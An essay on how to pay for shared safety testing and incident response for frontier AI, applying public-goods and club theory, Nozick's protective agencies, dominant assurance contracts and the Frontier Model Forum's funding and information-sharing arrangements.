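# Funding shared safeguards for frontier AI: voluntary, compulsory or mixed provision

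## What shared safeguards are and why paying for them is difficult

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of developers make. Shared safeguards are safety testing and incident response that protect people and firms other than whoever pays for them. Safety testing, done before or after a model is released, checks whether the model can cause serious harm and whether its protections work. Incident response means reporting, containing and investigating an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and repairing any damage.

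All of this costs money, and most of the people it protects do not pay. A bank that never uses a model still benefits if testers discover in time that the model can help thieves break into banks. Economists have long studied the same problem in lighthouses, streetlights and national defence. Much of what they learned applies to AI, but it has to be applied to each safeguard separately. "AI safety" includes things as different as a published test method, an expert's working week and a secret warning between companies, and there is no reason to expect one way of paying to suit them all.

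### The parts of a safeguard

A safety test follows a method, which consists of tasks, a procedure for running a model on them, and a scoring rule. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Running the test takes computing power and experts' time, and produces a finding, such as that a model can guide a beginner through breaking into a company's network. An evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that does this work. The evaluator may also issue a certificate, a statement that a named model has passed a named test.

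Incident response involves many of the same people. Someone cuts off the model's access to the systems it is damaging, investigators read the logs, and engineers repair what broke. Companies may also send each other threat reports that warn of a new way to attack or misuse a model. They keep these reports confidential because attackers would read them too.

How hard it is to fund each of these parts depends on whether it is rival and whether it is excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if someone can keep non-payers out. Rice is both rival and excludable. A public good is neither, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight that Bob pays for but cannot stop his neighbour Sally from using. A club good, such as a film in a cinema, is excludable, but members can share it with little loss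 to each other. The economist James Buchanan built a theory of clubs on such goods. A common-pool resource, such as fish in the open sea, is rival but not excludable, since anyone can catch the fish and every catch leaves fewer.

Sorted by these two properties, the safeguards look like this:

| Part | Does one use leave less for others? | Can anyone keep non-payers out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
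| Published methods and findings | No | No | Public good |
| Test questions | Yes, once developers train models on them | Only while the questions stay secret | Club good while secret, common-pool resource once public |
| Evaluators' time and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Confidential threat reports | Hardly, until membership grows so wide that reports leak | Yes | Club good |
| Certificate for one model | Yes, it vouches for that model only | Yes | Private good for the developer |
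| Containing an incident that could spread | No | No | Public good |
| Repairing one victim's systems | Yes | Yes | Private good |

Some entries in the table are less certain than they look. A certificate is a private good for the developer that holds it, but any customer can read it for free, and a careless certificate for one model lowers the value of every other certificate from the same evaluator. A finding can be either a public good or a club good, depending on whether its holder chooses to publish it or restrict access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about radio, which was a public good until digital technology let broadcasters exclude listeners who had not paid.

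The economist Paul Samuelson gave the theory of public goods its modern form in 1954. In a 1955 passage reprinted in Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods*, he called his public good a "strong polar case" and expected many real cases to be blends. Econlib's chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* also calls the orthodox definition highly restrictive.

Benchmarks are an example of a blend. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, class a well-designed frontier benchmark as a public good because one research group's use does not stop another's, and regulators, customers and the public all benefit from scores that they did not pay to produce. But in their model, the benchmark's questions can wear out. A question is best at separating strong systems from weak ones when its difficulty is close to what the best current models can do. The model multiplies this separating power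 by (1 − z), where z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to it. At z = 0.5 the question has lost half its power, and at z = 1 it measures nothing. Reading a score does not make the benchmark less useful to others, but training on its questions does, which is why the table lists test questions separately from methods and findings.

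Replacing worn-out questions takes experts, and the time they spend on one model is unavailable for another. Esposito and Zhang argue that few people can write questions hard enough for frontier models, and that a larger number of less expert writers cannot replace them. Their evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance from micro1, a company that recruits them for AI work. These workers earned more per hour there than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This is consistent with a shortage, although micro1 itself supplies this labour and the data do not separate out safety evaluators.

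### Externalities are something else

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. Baltzly (2024), in *Two (Lay) Dogmas on Externalities*, argues that externalities and public goods are distinct problems. Many writers treat them as the same problem, including the economist David Friedman, whom Baltzly quotes.

Baltzly, a philosopher, imagines a village of 100 households with a mosquito problem and a pilot who will spray the whole village for $10,000 a year. If 60 households agree to pay, the other 40 benefit for free, so the spraying is a public good and also produces an externality. If the mayor instead taxes every household $100, the spraying is still a public good, but Baltzly concludes that there is no externality because every household is part of the deal. In his second example, Charlie pays Alex to pave a private, gated road,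 and Brooke, who also lives on it, gets a smooth road for free. Brooke's benefit is an externality, but the road is not a public good because the gate keeps the public out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees about cases like the road but holds that every public good implies an externality. The disagreement is over who counts as a party to the decision. A household that opposed the mayor's tax has paid its $100 without agreeing to it, and on the definition above one could well say that it bears an externality. The tax example is therefore the weaker half of Baltzly's case.

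Another of his distinctions is unaffected by the objection and matters more for AI. An externality is a side effect of something that people already make or trade, whereas the worry about a public good is usually that nobody will make it at all. The danger that a released model poses to strangers is an externality, while a test method that no one has written is a missing public good. A charge on risky releases might reduce the danger without getting the method written, and a government that pays for the method does not thereby make developers act on the test results. Baltzly makes the same kind of distinction for vaccines, between the protection that one vaccination gives a few contacts and the immunity of a whole population.

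### Five developers and a testing budget

A free rider is someone who benefits from a good and leaves its cost to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the temptation to free ride with two people who each value a radio station at 100, when the station costs 150. If both pay half, each comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, the payer loses 50 and the other gains the full 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and the station isn't built. Two developers deciding whether to fund a standing incident team could face the same incentives.

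Most testing can be done in larger or smaller amounts, and a second hypothetical example, with invented numbers, fits that case better. Five developers pay into a common testing budget that totals G million dollars. Each developer values the budget at 4 ln G million dollars, and everyone else in the world combined values it at 80 ln G million. The example uses the natural logarithm, ln, because it rises more slowly as G grows, so each extra dollar of testing is worth less than the one before. When the budget is G million dollars, an extra dollar is worth about 4/G dollars to each developer.

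A developer deciding alone keeps paying as long as another dollar of testing brings it more than a dollar of benefit. It stops where 4/G = 1, or G = 4. This 4 million is the total from all five developers, so once the budget reaches it, none of them has a selfish reason to add more, no matter who paid.

If the five developers decide jointly, they count the benefit to all of them. An extra dollar is then worth 5 × 4/G = 20/G to them, so they stop at G = 20. Counting everyone else as well gives 20/G + 80/G = 100/G, so the efficient budget is 100 million. The five therefore provide a twenty-fifth of the efficient budget when they act separately, and would still provide only a fifth if they cooperated perfectly.

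The last two figures are based on Samuelson's condition. The lecture *Public Goods and Private Goods* explains it with two flatmates, Cecil and Dorothy, choosing how large a flat to rent. They should add up what each would give up for one more square foot, and the efficient size is the one at which that sum equals the extra rent. If the sum is higher, they should take a larger flat. With an ordinary private good, each buyer compares the price only with his own benefit, since nobody else can use what he buys.

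An agreement among the five would not be stable without enforcement. Suppose each promises 4 million dollars. A developer that keeps its promise gets a net benefit of 4 ln 20 − 4, or about 8.0 million. If it breaks the promise while the other four pay, the budget falls to 16 million, but its net benefit rises to 4 ln 16, or about 11.1 million. All five have the same incentive to break the promise. If they all do, the budget falls back to 4 million and each gets a net benefit of about 4.7 million, assuming they split the cost.

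The example rests on several assumptions:

- Each party's value for testing does not depend on how rich it is. The lecture's term for this is quasilinear utility, and without it there need not be a single efficient amount.
- A dollar of testing always costs a dollar, and contributions simply add up.
- Each developer knows the figures and cares only about its own gain.
- The outsiders pay nothing in the first two cases because they are too many to organise. If one body could spend on their behalf, it would go on to 80 million by itself, and the developers would then pay nothing.

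Changing the number of developers hardly helps. If ten developers decide separately instead of five, they still fund a total of 4 million, while the amount they would jointly want doubles to 40 million. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* proves this in general for identical contributors whose efforts add up. It also shows that when contributors differ, the one with the most to gain per dollar pays for everything. If one of the five valued testing at 6 ln G, it would fund 6 million alone and the other four would pay nothing.

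Esposito and Zhang find the same shortfall when they model the producer of the tests. In their model, a private producer of benchmarks captures only a fraction α of the value that valid measurement creates, so it ignores the rest when deciding how much to invest. In the five-developer example, α is 4/100 for each developer. Nobody knows the real figure, and they list measuring it as an open question. They show that private investment falls short whenever α is below 1, but not how large the shortfall is.

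Real people free ride less than the arithmetic predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard experiment. Ten students, for example, each receive 10 euros and may put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If all give everything, each leaves with 20 euros, but a student who gives nothing while the rest give everything leaves with 28, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. In practice, contributions typically come to between 40% and 60% of the best possible total. They fall when the group plays repeatedly and rise when players can talk face to face. Five AI companies can talk to each other, but unlike the students, they compete and answer to investors. The experiments therefore give only mild grounds for expecting a total above 4 million, and no grounds for expecting the developers to count the other 80 ln G.

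### When efforts do not simply add up

The example adds the five contributions together. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that separate efforts can combine in other ways, and that the amount of free riding depends on how they combine.

Under the sum rule, the community gets the total of what everyone contributes. A common pool of test questions written by five developers roughly follows this rule, because every sound question widens the coverage no matter who wrote it.

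Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest individual effort sets the level of protection for the whole community. Safeguards against misuse can work this way. If five models are available, someone who wants help with a cyberattack will try them all and use the one that refuses least, so the stronger safeguards on the other four do little to protect the victim.

Under the opposite rule, called best-shot, only the largest effort counts. If all five models share a flaw and five teams look for a repair, everyone can use the best repair once the team that found it publishes it, and the other four teams' work adds nothing.

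Hirshleifer found that the shortfall tends to be much milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and worse under best shot. To see why the weakest-link rule helps, suppose each of the five developers spends x million dollars on its own protections and everyone's safety depends on the lowest x, with the same values as before. Each developer will spend up to x = 4 if the others do too. Deciding jointly, the five compare a marginal benefit of 20/x with a marginal cost of 5, because all five must raise their spending together, and they also stop at x = 4. The developers therefore do not free ride on one another, a result Varian proves for any number of identical contributors. But his model has no outsiders. Including the benefit to outsiders gives 100/x = 5, or x = 20, five times what the developers would choose.

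If four developers each spend only 1 million, the fifth gains nothing by spending 2 million, so the group can get stuck at any common level below 4 million. Varian notes that a legal standard of care can give everyone the same higher level to aim for.

Best shot calls for a different remedy. Having five teams each spend a little is wasteful, so it is usually efficient for everyone to pay the team that can do the work most cheaply to do all of it. In Varian's model, where effort has a constant cost, the total is 4 million, the same as under the sum rule. Hirshleifer's finding that best shot is worse must therefore depend on features missing from that model. The experiments support Hirshleifer's finding. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer 1989), players contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the prediction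 that free riding would be lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot.

Few real goods depend only on the lowest or the highest effort. Cornes (2007) works with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, in which the lowest or highest effort matters most but the others also count. Preventing misuse is probably a weaker-link good, since an attacker turned away by four good models may find that the fifth is not capable enough to help much.

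### Who pays, and who decides the rest

Voluntary provision is funding that anyone asked to pay may decline without legal penalty. Compulsory provision raises money through a tax, a legal duty to buy something, or a levy, which is a charge the law puts on a defined group of firms for a stated purpose. In mixed provision, the law compels one part of the arrangement, such as payment, testing or access to the models, and leaves another part voluntary.

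Compulsion can in principle reach the 100 million that voluntary agreement does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an ideal version, the Lindahl tax, which charges each person according to how much they value a little more of the good. In the five-developer example, it would take 4 million from each developer and 80 million from everyone else. Each developer would pay no more than an equal share of the 20 million budget and would get five times as much testing. But no government can look up these values, and a developer that expects its bill to depend on its stated interest has a strong incentive to claim it has none. Economists have designed payment schemes that make it in each participant's interest to report honestly, but these need large side payments to work. A real tax or levy rests on somebody's estimate, which can be too high or too low.

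Mixed provision raises the concern that public money will merely replace private money. For the five selfish developers, it would do so dollar for dollar. If 3 million of tax money went into the budget, their own total would drop from 4 million to 1 million. Actual donors cut back much less in studies of public radio cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which found that a dollar of government support reduced private giving by only 12 to 19 cents. But radio listeners give partly out of loyalty or a sense of fairness, which may or may not motivate a company.

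"Compulsory" can also refer to four separate questions: who pays, who chooses the evaluator, who must submit to testing, and who sees the result. Mixed arrangements can fail in different ways depending on which of these the law settles. A legislature could tax everyone to fund an evaluator but let developers refuse it access to their models, so the evaluator might have plenty of money and no model to test. It could instead require every developer to undergo testing but let each one choose its evaluator, in which case every model would be tested but developers might shop for a lenient evaluator.

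Esposito and Zhang give a reason to take the choice of evaluator as seriously as the funding. Whoever controls a benchmark can make an AI model look better than it is without falsifying scores, by choosing which abilities to test and when to retire a question. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the incentive to do this grows with the stakes attached to the score, so a law that makes a test decisive for a product's release also increases the incentive to manipulate the test.

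A benchmark's questions should stay secret while they are in use, because publishing them makes them less useful for testing. But the public should know who runs the benchmark, how its makers select evaluators and check for leaks, and when they retire old questions.

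## Protection by consent: Nozick's protective agencies and conditional contracts

Many libertarians think that taking money from people who have wronged nobody is itself a wrong, even when the money buys something useful. If they are right, only people who agree to pay can rightly be made to fund shared safeguards. The best-known attempt to work out how much protection such agreement can provide is the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick wrote about police and courts, not AI, but any voluntary scheme for AI safeguards faces two questions he raised: what kinds of protection a firm can sell, and what people may do about a risk they never agreed to bear.

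### From mutual aid to a minimal state

Nozick starts with people who have rights and no government. Following John Locke, he supposes that each of them may defend himself, take compensation from anyone who harms him, and punish the offender. But people judge their own cases in their own favor and retaliate too hard, which starts feuds that neither side can reliably end. A weak person also cannot enforce his rights against a strong one.

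They can respond by forming mutual-protection associations, in which every member answers every other member's call. Everyone is then always on call, even for the quarrels of the most paranoid member. When two members fall out, an association that stays neutral risks splitting into factions. The associations that survive therefore adopt a procedure for finding out who is in the right, and they hire specialists to do the work. Protection becomes a business that offers different policies at different prices.

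Several agencies may operate in one area at first, and their clients will sometimes quarrel. If the agencies fight and one keeps winning, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins near its own base, clients move or switch agencies until each agency has its own territory. Evenly matched agencies will tire of fighting and agree on a common court. In all these cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under a single system. Nozick thinks protection tends towards monopoly because an agency's protection is worth less when the people it protects against have a stronger agency.

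A few people, whom Nozick calls independents, will not have joined. One of them might decide by reading tea leaves that a client has robbed him, and then punish the client. Nozick argues that the dominant agency may stop him, because anyone may resist a procedure that is unreliable or that nobody has shown to be reliable. The agency has no special rights, only those its individual clients already had. But it is the strongest party, so in practice its judgement of procedures prevails. Nozick uses the term "ultraminimal state" for an agency that enforces this monopoly but protects only paying customers.

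The last step extends protection to people who have not paid the full price. The ban leaves an independent unable to deter clients who attack him, even if he would only ever have punished the guilty. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who forbid a risky activity for their own security must make up for the disadvantage this causes. The cheapest way for the agency to do so is to protect independents against its clients. It owes only the part of the price that an independent can't comfortably cover. If the plainest policy costs 100 dollars a month, and an independent would have spent 30 on protecting himself and can comfortably spare another 40, the agency owes him 30. Once it pays such sums, Nozick counts it as a minimal state, and he believes it became one without a founding contract and without violating anyone's rights.

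### Why customers pay for police and free ride on armies

Nozick expects few clients to cancel their policies and wait for the subsidised version, because the subsidy goes only to people who could not buy protection without hardship and covers only attacks by paying clients. This second limit makes a policy more valuable as the number of free riders grows. In a town of 1,000 where 950 people pay, each outsider is protected against those 950. If only 500 pay, he is protected against those 500 and faces the other 499 outsiders alone.

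This works because an agency can limit its services to clients, for example by recovering only their stolen cars. Other people may still benefit, since burglars may avoid a street where most houses have guards, but Nozick sets this spillover aside. The benefits of an army at the border are almost all spillover, because it cannot protect subscribers from an invasion without also protecting their neighbours. Econlib describes the problem of national defence as one in which a person's benefit does not depend on their contribution. It adds that spending labelled "defence" may defend nobody and can even provoke enemies. Spending labelled "AI safety" may likewise fail to reduce risk, or even increase it.

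AI incidents call for both kinds of protection. A firm can sell repairs to a single victim, but containing an attack protects everyone it might have reached. Nozick himself explains why people would be reluctant to sign up for the second kind. An agreement that needs nearly everyone to join will usually still work if one person doesn't, so each person has a reason to stay out while the others bind themselves. He was discussing an agreement to found a state, but the same reasoning applies to a joint fund for containing AI incidents.

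### Do people owe anything for benefits they did not request?

Defenders of compulsory payment can reply that people who enjoy a benefit owe something for it. The philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls proposed a similar principle of fairness, which holds that when some people restrict themselves under the rules of a just and mutually useful venture, those who benefit must do their part too.

Nozick asks the reader to imagine that 364 neighbours have found a public address system and each take a day to play records, read the news and tell stories. You have enjoyed some of it through your window for 138 days, and now it is your turn. He thinks you owe nothing, because you might prefer a free day and no broadcasts to a year of broadcasts that takes a day of your time. He also thinks it would not be enough to limit the principle to people who gain more than they give up. You might gain the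 least and still have to give a whole day, or you might want the group to broadcast something else. His other example is a person who throws a book into your house and then takes your money for it.

On this view, a developer that uses a rival's published test method owes the rival nothing. That seems right for test methods, but it is harder to accept when the benefit is physical safety. Klosko argues in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* that people can owe a share of the cost of a public good they never sought if it is worth its cost to them, they cannot live a satisfactory life without it, and its benefits and burdens are fairly distributed. His main example is national defence. The loudspeaker does not meet these conditions, because people can live well without it.

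*A Liberal Proposal to Justify State Authority* argues that Klosko's theory cannot withstand Nozick's objection, and tries to rebuild it around voluntary consent. The objection has force, because calling a good indispensable presumes that a person wants it, and Nozick's neighbour was objecting to that kind of presumption. But the loudspeaker example is persuasive in large part because the benefit is trivial. Many people would prefer silence to amusing stories, whereas very few would want a failure spreading through hospital networks to go uncontained. Klosko's conditions make a decent case for charging everyone to contain such a failure.

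They are less useful for deciding how much to charge. Some protection against catastrophe may be indispensable, while the ninetieth million dollars spent on testing is useful but not essential. No one's fair share is a definite amount until someone sets the total, and people who accept a duty to pay their share can disagree about that total by a factor of ten.

### Rothbard, Friedman and the hard problem

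Nozick was arguing against both anarchists and defenders of larger states. Mack, in an essay also called *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, recounts a long conversation in the late 1960s in which the economist Murray Rothbard confronted Nozick with the claim that even a minimal state is unjust. Individualist anarchists object to the state's monopoly on force and to its making some people pay for others' protection. They want protective agencies to remain competing firms.

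In his reply to the book, *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State* (Mises Daily), Rothbard rejects the step from risk to prohibition. He argues that if fear of other people's risky conduct can justify force, it can justify any tyranny. His own test for when force is permissible is very strict. Nozick quotes an earlier passage in which Rothbard says blackmail would be legal in a free society because it involves no violence or threat of violence. Under that test, it is hard to see how strangers could stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model before it had hurt anyone.

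Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, also argues that Nozick's justification fails at every step. Even if it fails, anarchism does not follow, since a state might be justified in some other way.

The economist David Friedman likewise wants to go further than Nozick. In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), he would have firms sell courts and law as well as policing. Reason's *The God of the Machinery* discusses the chapter on this, "Police, Courts, and Laws—on the Market". But he titled another chapter "National Defense: The Hard Problem", and according to Econlib, he admits there that anarchists, himself included, do not yet have a good solution. He also writes that he would keep a tax-funded army if defence proved impossible without one. Containing an AI incident that could spread anywhere is more like national defence than policing.

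Libertarians have suggested ways to fund such goods. C4SS's *Funding Public Goods* recommends having people collect from their friends and co-workers, as the American charity United Way does, because few people like to look stingy in front of their peers. It also takes up the philosopher David Schmidtz's idea of a money-back guarantee for contributors, which economists have since strengthened.

### Agreeing in advance to be outvoted

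James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), allow for compulsion within a theory of consent. People who share a building may all consent to a rule that lets a majority order roof repairs, knowing that they will sometimes have to pay for repairs they voted against.

Tarko (2021), in *Self-Governance, Robust Political Economy, and the Reform of Public Administration*, explains how the theory chooses between rules. A collective decision imposes external costs on people who disagree with it or had no part in it, and these fall as the rule requires more people to agree. But the time and effort of reaching agreement, the decision-making costs, rise. The best rule minimises the sum. If five developers must decide how many of them have to approve a testing requirement before it binds them all, the costs might look like this, in invented millions of dollars:

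| Approvals required | External costs | Decision-making costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

On these figures, all five would be better off accepting majority rule, even though any of them may later have to pay for tests it opposed. Requiring unanimity would more than double the total.

A strict follower of Nozick would object that people have not consented to an agreement merely because they would have accepted it, and states rarely ask anyone to sign one. The table also counts only harm to the developers. They could unanimously agree to very weak testing, which would impose no external costs on one another but large ones on everyone else. Tarko counts harm to people outside the deciding group as an external cost, so the theory requires a wider vote whenever the danger extends beyond the developers.

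Tarko is equally wary of assuming that government will correct market failures. Industry can capture regulators, experts can overrate themselves, and voters can be ignorant or biased. Voter ignorance is partly a free-rider problem, because finding out which candidate would fund good AI testing takes effort, and people who made no effort benefit just as much if the better candidate wins. Showing that voluntary funding falls short therefore does not show that a state would do better. Tarko would compare legislatures and regulators with courts and with markets in which private firms certify products. He does not always favour less government, though. He concludes that American federal agencies overregulate private goods such as medicine and underregulate public goods such as clean air.

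The argument from government failure is sound, but it can't show that the state will do worse than voluntary arrangements. Voting costs much less than donating 4 million dollars, and once a majority has passed a tax, the revenue no longer depends on each taxpayer's goodwill. Nozick reasonably proposes first seeing how much voluntary arrangements can achieve, then asking whether the state's remedy is worse than the problems that remain.

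### A contract that pays when it fails

An assurance contract is a promise to pay that binds only if enough others make the same promise. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains its appeal with villagers who need a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. A villager may stay at home because he expects the dike to be too low and his labour to be wasted, or because he expects the others to finish it without him. Starting work only when enough people have signed up prevents wasted labour, and requiring everyone to sign up also prevents anyone from leaving the job to the others.

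Five developers could use the same device to fund a shared testing facility that costs $20 million. Each values the facility at $6 million and would pay $4 million under a contract that takes effect only if all five sign. If they do, each gains $2 million. But a developer that expects another to refuse gains nothing by signing, so it may not bother. Any outcome in which two or more refuse is stable, because no single refuser can get the facility funded by signing instead. There are 26 such outcomes, and only one stable outcome in which the facility is funded.

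Tabarrok's change is to pay the people who signed if the contract fails. Say an organiser promises each signer 0.2 million in that event. A developer then faces these payoffs, in millions of dollars:

| What the other four do | Payoff from signing | Payoff from declining |
|---|---|---|
| All four sign | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0 |
| At least one declines | 0.2 | 0 |

Signing is better in both rows. Game theorists call a choice dominant when it is best whatever the others do, which gives the dominant assurance contract its name. Even a developer that expects failure should sign, to collect the 0.2 million. If all five reason this way, the facility goes ahead and the organiser never pays the bonus. The bonus can be small, as long as it exceeds the cost of signing.

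In Tabarrok's model, an organiser without competitors would charge each developer just under 6 million and make a profit of nearly 10 million on the facility. Competition between organisers would push the price down towards 4 million.

Everything depends on requiring all five signatures. That gives each developer a veto, so an organiser might prefer to settle for four. The price then has to rise to 5 million for four payments to cover the cost, and the payoffs become:

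| Number of others who sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from declining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 0 |
| 2 or fewer | 0.2 | 0 |

A developer that expects the other four to sign now does better by declining and using the facility for free, so signing is no longer the dominant strategy. The temptation Nozick saw in nearly unanimous agreements returns. Tabarrok shows that the project can still succeed, because an outcome in which exactly four sign is stable. But there are five such outcomes, and each developer would like to be the one that stays out. If they cannot agree on which one it will be and each decides at random, the stable probability of signing is about 54%, and the facility goes ahead only about 24% of the time. Tabarrok notes that such random choice is possible but leaves it out of his solution.

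The problem disappears if the organiser can exclude non-signers. A developer that declines then gets nothing even if the other four sign, so signing is dominant again, however many signatures the contract requires. The organiser can keep firms that have not paid out of a secure laboratory, but cannot stop them from using a published finding.

The organiser also has to know what the facility is worth to each developer. If one of the five secretly values it at 3 million, that developer will refuse to pay 4 million, and the organiser will owe the other four 0.8 million. Tabarrok works out the case in which values are private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum. With five people, the most profitable contract requires three signatures and succeeds half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce.

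These contracts work less well for larger groups. Tabarrok thought the organiser's expected profit would grow in proportion to the number of people, but *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* finds that it grows only with the square root of that number. Tabarrok's own formula supports the correction, because it multiplies the payments by the probability that exactly the required number sign, the only case in which every signature is decisive, and that probability shrinks as the group grows. If the good is worth between 0 and 1 dollar to each of 100 people and the contract needs 50 signatures, the formula gives a profit of 0.5 × 50 × 0.08, or about 2 dollars, on a good worth about 50 dollars to the group. For 10,000 people, it gives about 20 dollars on a good worth about 5,000. Such contracts are close to ideally suited to a handful of developers with similar and well-known interests,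 but close to the worst fit for the public, which gains most from testing in the five-developer example.

A dominant assurance contract would also change the laboratory game with ten students and a doubled pot. All ten would be asked to sign over their full 10 euros, and if anyone refused, those who had signed would get their money back plus 1 euro. A student who signed would leave with 20 euros if everyone else signed and 11 if not, while one who refused would leave with 10. Experiments give some support to this reasoning. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports that Cason and Zubrickas found in a 2017 experiment that dominant assurance contracts increased the provision of public goods. Liu, Li and Swallow (2020), in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*, ran a pilot field experiment on raising money for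 farmland practices that benefit the environment.

A laboratory experiment can ensure that participants understand the rules and trust the refund, but it does not reproduce a developer's worry that the facility will help a rival more. Cato Unbound claims only that conditional contracts might pay for bridges, harbours, ramparts and canals, and accepts that fleets and armies may need different institutions.

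### Buying protection and bearing a risk

Even if all five developers signed the contract, they would be consenting only to pay for a testing facility. Testing does not remove all risk, and most of the people who bear the remaining risk have not signed anything.

Nozick considers three responses to conduct that might violate other people's rights: forbidding it, allowing it if the person compensates those actually harmed, or allowing it if the person compensates everyone exposed to the risk. He admits having no principled way to say how probable a harm must be before others may forbid the conduct. Libertarians disagree over much the same question when people refuse vaccination. Compensation after the event does little for people who have been killed, and a developer may not have enough money to pay it, which is one reason for proposals to make developers carry insurance, such as the one from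 AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Nozick raises a similar concern about people who cannot cover the harm they may do, asking why others should bear the cost of their freedom.

Nozick also discusses the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death. Drivers are an example, since each endangers the others and each gets to drive. The trade works less well for frontier AI because a farmer without a model cannot expose an AI developer to a similar danger, although the farmer may get cheaper software or better medicine in return.

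People who stopped a dangerous release might not owe the developer compensation either. Nozick's principle of compensation covers people who are barred from activities that are common and important in ordinary life, such as driving. He says that residents who stop a factory from using a very risky process need not compensate its owner, and training a frontier model seems closer to running that factory than to driving.

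Nozick's theory has more trouble when several small risks add up. Five developers might each impose a risk too small to forbid, even though the total is too great to tolerate. Nozick allows people to act together against the total risk, but he finds that no person or group is entitled to choose which of the risky activities may continue. The developers could agree to divide a limit on the total risk among themselves but, as he points out, each would gain by staying out of the agreement while the others held back.

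A dominant assurance contract cannot obtain the missing consent from everyone exposed to the risk. If it required every signature, one refusal anywhere in the world would stop a release. If it required fewer, it would not bind those who refused to sign. Buchanan and Tullock would instead have the people at risk choose a decision rule, and the result of a later vote would bind those who lost it.

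## An industry club: the Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund

Sharing the cost of a safeguard is much easier when the people who pay can keep everyone else out. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), Buchanan worked out how large such a group should be. If a club shares a swimming pool, each new member lowers the fee for the others but also makes the pool more crowded, so the club should admit people until the extra crowding from one more would outweigh the savings. It should choose the pool's size at the same time, because a bigger pool holds more swimmers before it feels full.

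A confidential exchange for threat reports is similar, except that the crowding takes the form of leaks. Suppose the exchange costs 3.6 million dollars a year to run and its reports are worth 2 million a year to each member. Each member also expects to lose 0.1 million for every other member, since every firm that holds the reports might let them out. With these invented figures, the yearly costs per member in millions are:

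| Members | Fee | Loss from leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 1.11 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 1.40 |

The best size for the club is six members. A developer that refused to pay would save its 0.6 million fee but lose access to reports worth 1.5 million, after allowing for leaks, so even a selfish developer would pay. If the club could not exclude non-payers, the developer would keep the 0.6 million and still read the reports.

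Unlike a new swimmer at a pool, who brings only a fee, a new developer also brings its own reports, so the best exchange is probably larger than the table suggests. But a developer can pay its fee and read everyone else's reports while holding back its own embarrassing ones. Excluding firms that don't pay therefore stops free riding on the fee but does much less to stop free riding on the information.

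### Who belongs and what they pay

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing frontier AI has to such a club. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for this purpose, as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a firm can qualify without having the most capable model. In May 2026 the members were still these six, and did not include Elon Musk's xAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

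Member fees pay for the Forum. Its tax return for the year to June 2024, which Siviq reproduces, records 2 million dollars in dues and about 1.03 million in spending, a fifth of it on lawyers. The annual report gives revenue of 2 million for fiscal 2024 and 3 million for fiscal 2025. Neither document gives the fee for each firm. A flat fee of 500,000 dollars would yield 2 million from four founders and 3 million from six members, and would match the 500,000 dollars in unpaid bills that the return lists as owed to the Forum. Other arrangements could also produce these figures.

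Each voting member appoints one director, so the firms that pay also control the budget.

### Warnings and common standards

In March 2025 all the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to do what its developer built it to refuse. Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and capabilities of concern are abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. The agreement restricted the exchange to members, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

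The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* explains that members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. Without this restriction, a developer would have little reason to report a flaw in its own model, because rivals could use the report to win its customers.

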